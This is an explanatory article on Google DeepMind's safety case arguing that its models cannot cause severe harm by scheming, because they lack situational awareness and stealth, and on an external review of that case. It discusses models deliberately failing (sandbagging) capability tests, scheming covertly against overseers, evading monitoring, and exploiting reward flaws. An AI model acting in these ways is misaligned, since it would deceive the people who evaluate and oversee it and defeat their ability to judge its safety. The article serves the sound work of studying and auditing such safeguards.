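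A model reaches the level only if it has enough situational awareness and enough stealth. If every model became situationally aware, Google could still clear any model that lacked stealth, and its decision would depend entirely on the stealth tests.

### When an assurance lapses

It is still useful for an evaluator to learn that all current models have situational awareness, because it means that one reason for trusting them no longer applies. To establish this, the evaluator has to compare current models with old ones. Adding old models to the panel of 20 was misleading because the evaluator wanted to know what separates current models from each other. Here, the evaluator wants to know whether an argument that used to hold still does, so old models are the right comparison.

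Knowing when the assurance lapsed also helps a developer find the decisions that depended on it. If a future Gemini model is as deceptive as the outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro to be, and also has situational awareness, Google DeepMind can't give the same answer again and would have to rely only on the model's lack of stealth. The original argument still covers older models that lack situational awareness, which matters if people continue to use them.

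The exact date on which the assurance lapsed is usually uncertain. If one model fails the awareness tests in November and its successor passes in February, the capability seems to have appeared between the two, but a better testing method might later show that the November model already had it. The first passed test therefore gives only the latest possible date.

Partial results make the date harder to determine. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three challenges that earlier models had failed, but did poorly on some others. Whether it has "basic" awareness depends on where the developer sets the pass mark, and a developer who sets it after seeing the results can postpone the date. It would be better to state in advance which results would end the assurance.

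### An external review

Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and was able to comment on a draft.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. They looked for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a step if left unresolved. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the logic, worked out on its own how a model could cause severe harm, and asked whether each test result would be more likely if the claim it supported were true than if it were false. They tried to show that the system was not safe, because people who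 write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour.

Google DeepMind cited two works as evidence of an expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic awareness. Barrett and colleagues say the first, by Ajeya Cotra, supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but doesn't specify how much. The second, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that require no awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developer rewards it. Other papers cited in the safety case show that researchers can measure awareness and that it seems to increase with model size, but they don't identify a dangerous level. The reviewers conclude that the sources support at most the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

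This leaves open whether "basic" awareness is the right minimum. An error would compromise safety only if scheming takes less than basic awareness, because a model could then fail every test of basic awareness and still be dangerous. If scheming takes more, the safety case is cautious and may withhold clearance from some harmless models.

A model may also not need to work out its situation itself. Barrett and colleagues point out that an employee could supply the relevant information in a prompt, or give the model far more access than its task requires. They describe three scenarios in which such mistakes lead to severe harm, and in all three they consider awareness and stealth helpful but not necessary. The scenarios are imagined, so they don't refute the safety case as an observed incident would, but they do show that the harm may require certain information without requiring the model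 to discover it.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The safety case infers the need for stealth from a comparison with human employees. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found no detailed evidence for this premise in the safety case and regard it as an intuitive analogy. They offer two historical counterexamples:

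- On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

In both incidents, a single change reached an important system because ordinary controls failed, and nobody hid anything. If the incidents count as severe harm, they belong in cell a, which is for harm that occurs without the supposed requirement.

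Phuong and colleagues didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion. By the reviewers' own standard, the CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample but Knight Capital isn't, because its losses were less than half that amount. In other work, Google DeepMind has described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and it is debatable whether even the CrowdStrike outage would qualify.

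### Doubts about the tests

Barrett and colleagues count the 11 awareness challenges as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them test whether the model notices that it can't complete its task without changing a configuration file. The three challenges that Gemini 3.1 Pro newly mastered are probably all among these nine, so they may reflect a single improvement.

A model could also fail for reasons unrelated to awareness, such as giving up too early or using its tools badly. Most of the challenges take place in one session, so they wouldn't detect awareness that a model builds up over many sessions using stored notes. The reviewers consider the results moderate evidence that models don't reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that they lack the awareness that matters in real use. They reach a similar judgement about the stealth tests.

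Sandbagging is a particular problem here, because a model that fails an awareness test on purpose must already know something about its situation. The safety case doesn't prove that this didn't happen. Passing a test is good evidence that a model has the capability, but failing is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The safety case relies on failures to show that the capability is missing, and it draws a strong conclusion from that absence.

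### Developers are building what the case says is missing

Barrett and colleagues' most basic concern is that Google DeepMind's models are safe because they lack certain capabilities, which the company has commercial reasons to create. An assistant that understands its own situation can do more work without supervision. Planning, creativity and the ability to understand what others believe also make a model more useful, but all of these could contribute to stealth.

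AI developers are working to remove the limitation on which their safety argument relies, whereas the operators of an archive that keeps its oxygen low to prevent fires are unlikely to add oxygen. That makes this requirement different from one that models happen not to meet, so the reviewers want the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

According to the review, the case was meant to cover a model's immediate successors for four months. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out three months after Gemini 3 Pro and showed the sharp improvement on three awareness challenges. Google would have missed this improvement if it had relied on the earlier tests for the full four months. It did test the new model, and the overall conclusion hadn't changed, but part of the earlier evidence was already outdated.

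### The best defence of the argument

Much of the criticism depends on how broadly one reads the safety case. Its main claim, shown in a diagram, is that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if misaligned, but most of the text covers only severe harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues understand that the broader wording was intentional, because Google DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm either way. They recommend narrowing the claim or adding arguments that cover the other ways harm could happen.

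The narrower claim is much easier to defend. A safety case about scheming doesn't have to rule out accidents like those at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, or the failures without awareness that Ngo and colleagues describe. Scheming is covert by definition, so it requires *some* stealth, and it is hard to see how a model could scheme against overseers without any idea that they exist.

This doesn't show that a model needs to be as stealthy as the best humans. If an honest mistake can pass through ordinary controls and cause billions of dollars in damage, a misaligned model with the same access may only have to make a harmful change look routine. The CrowdStrike incident is therefore good evidence that scheming could require less stealth than Phuong and colleagues assumed, though it is weak evidence that scheming requires none.

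How much stealth a model needs also depends on oversight, and a model that nobody monitors needs none. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that developers may monitor AI less closely than they monitor employees, especially if it writes more code than people can review. But a developer can raise the required level of stealth by improving its monitoring. No similar measure is likely to make situational awareness rare again, because customers want it. Once awareness is universal, better oversight is the main way to keep the argument sound.

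Barrett and colleagues would go further and have developers show that a model has neither capability, because they think either one might be enough for severe harm. This would protect against mistakes about what the harm requires, but the safety case would stop holding sooner. Google DeepMind's version holds until models have both situational awareness and stealth, while this one would fail if situational awareness alone became universal.

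Google DeepMind can also argue that a safety case that holds only for a limited time is better than none. The reviewers call this one unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, and praise the company for releasing the tests. Because the safety case lists the capabilities it depends on, outsiders can check whether new models have acquired them, which a general assurance of safety would not allow.

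The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is demanding for an exploratory paper. Its exploratory status has been a weaker defence since April 2026, when Google made situational awareness and stealth part of its formal rules for accepting risk. Under those rules, if a model has both capabilities and safeguards don't reduce the risk enough, Google can still accept the risk by showing that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. This requires judging whether the model is aligned, the harder problem that the original argument was designed to avoid.
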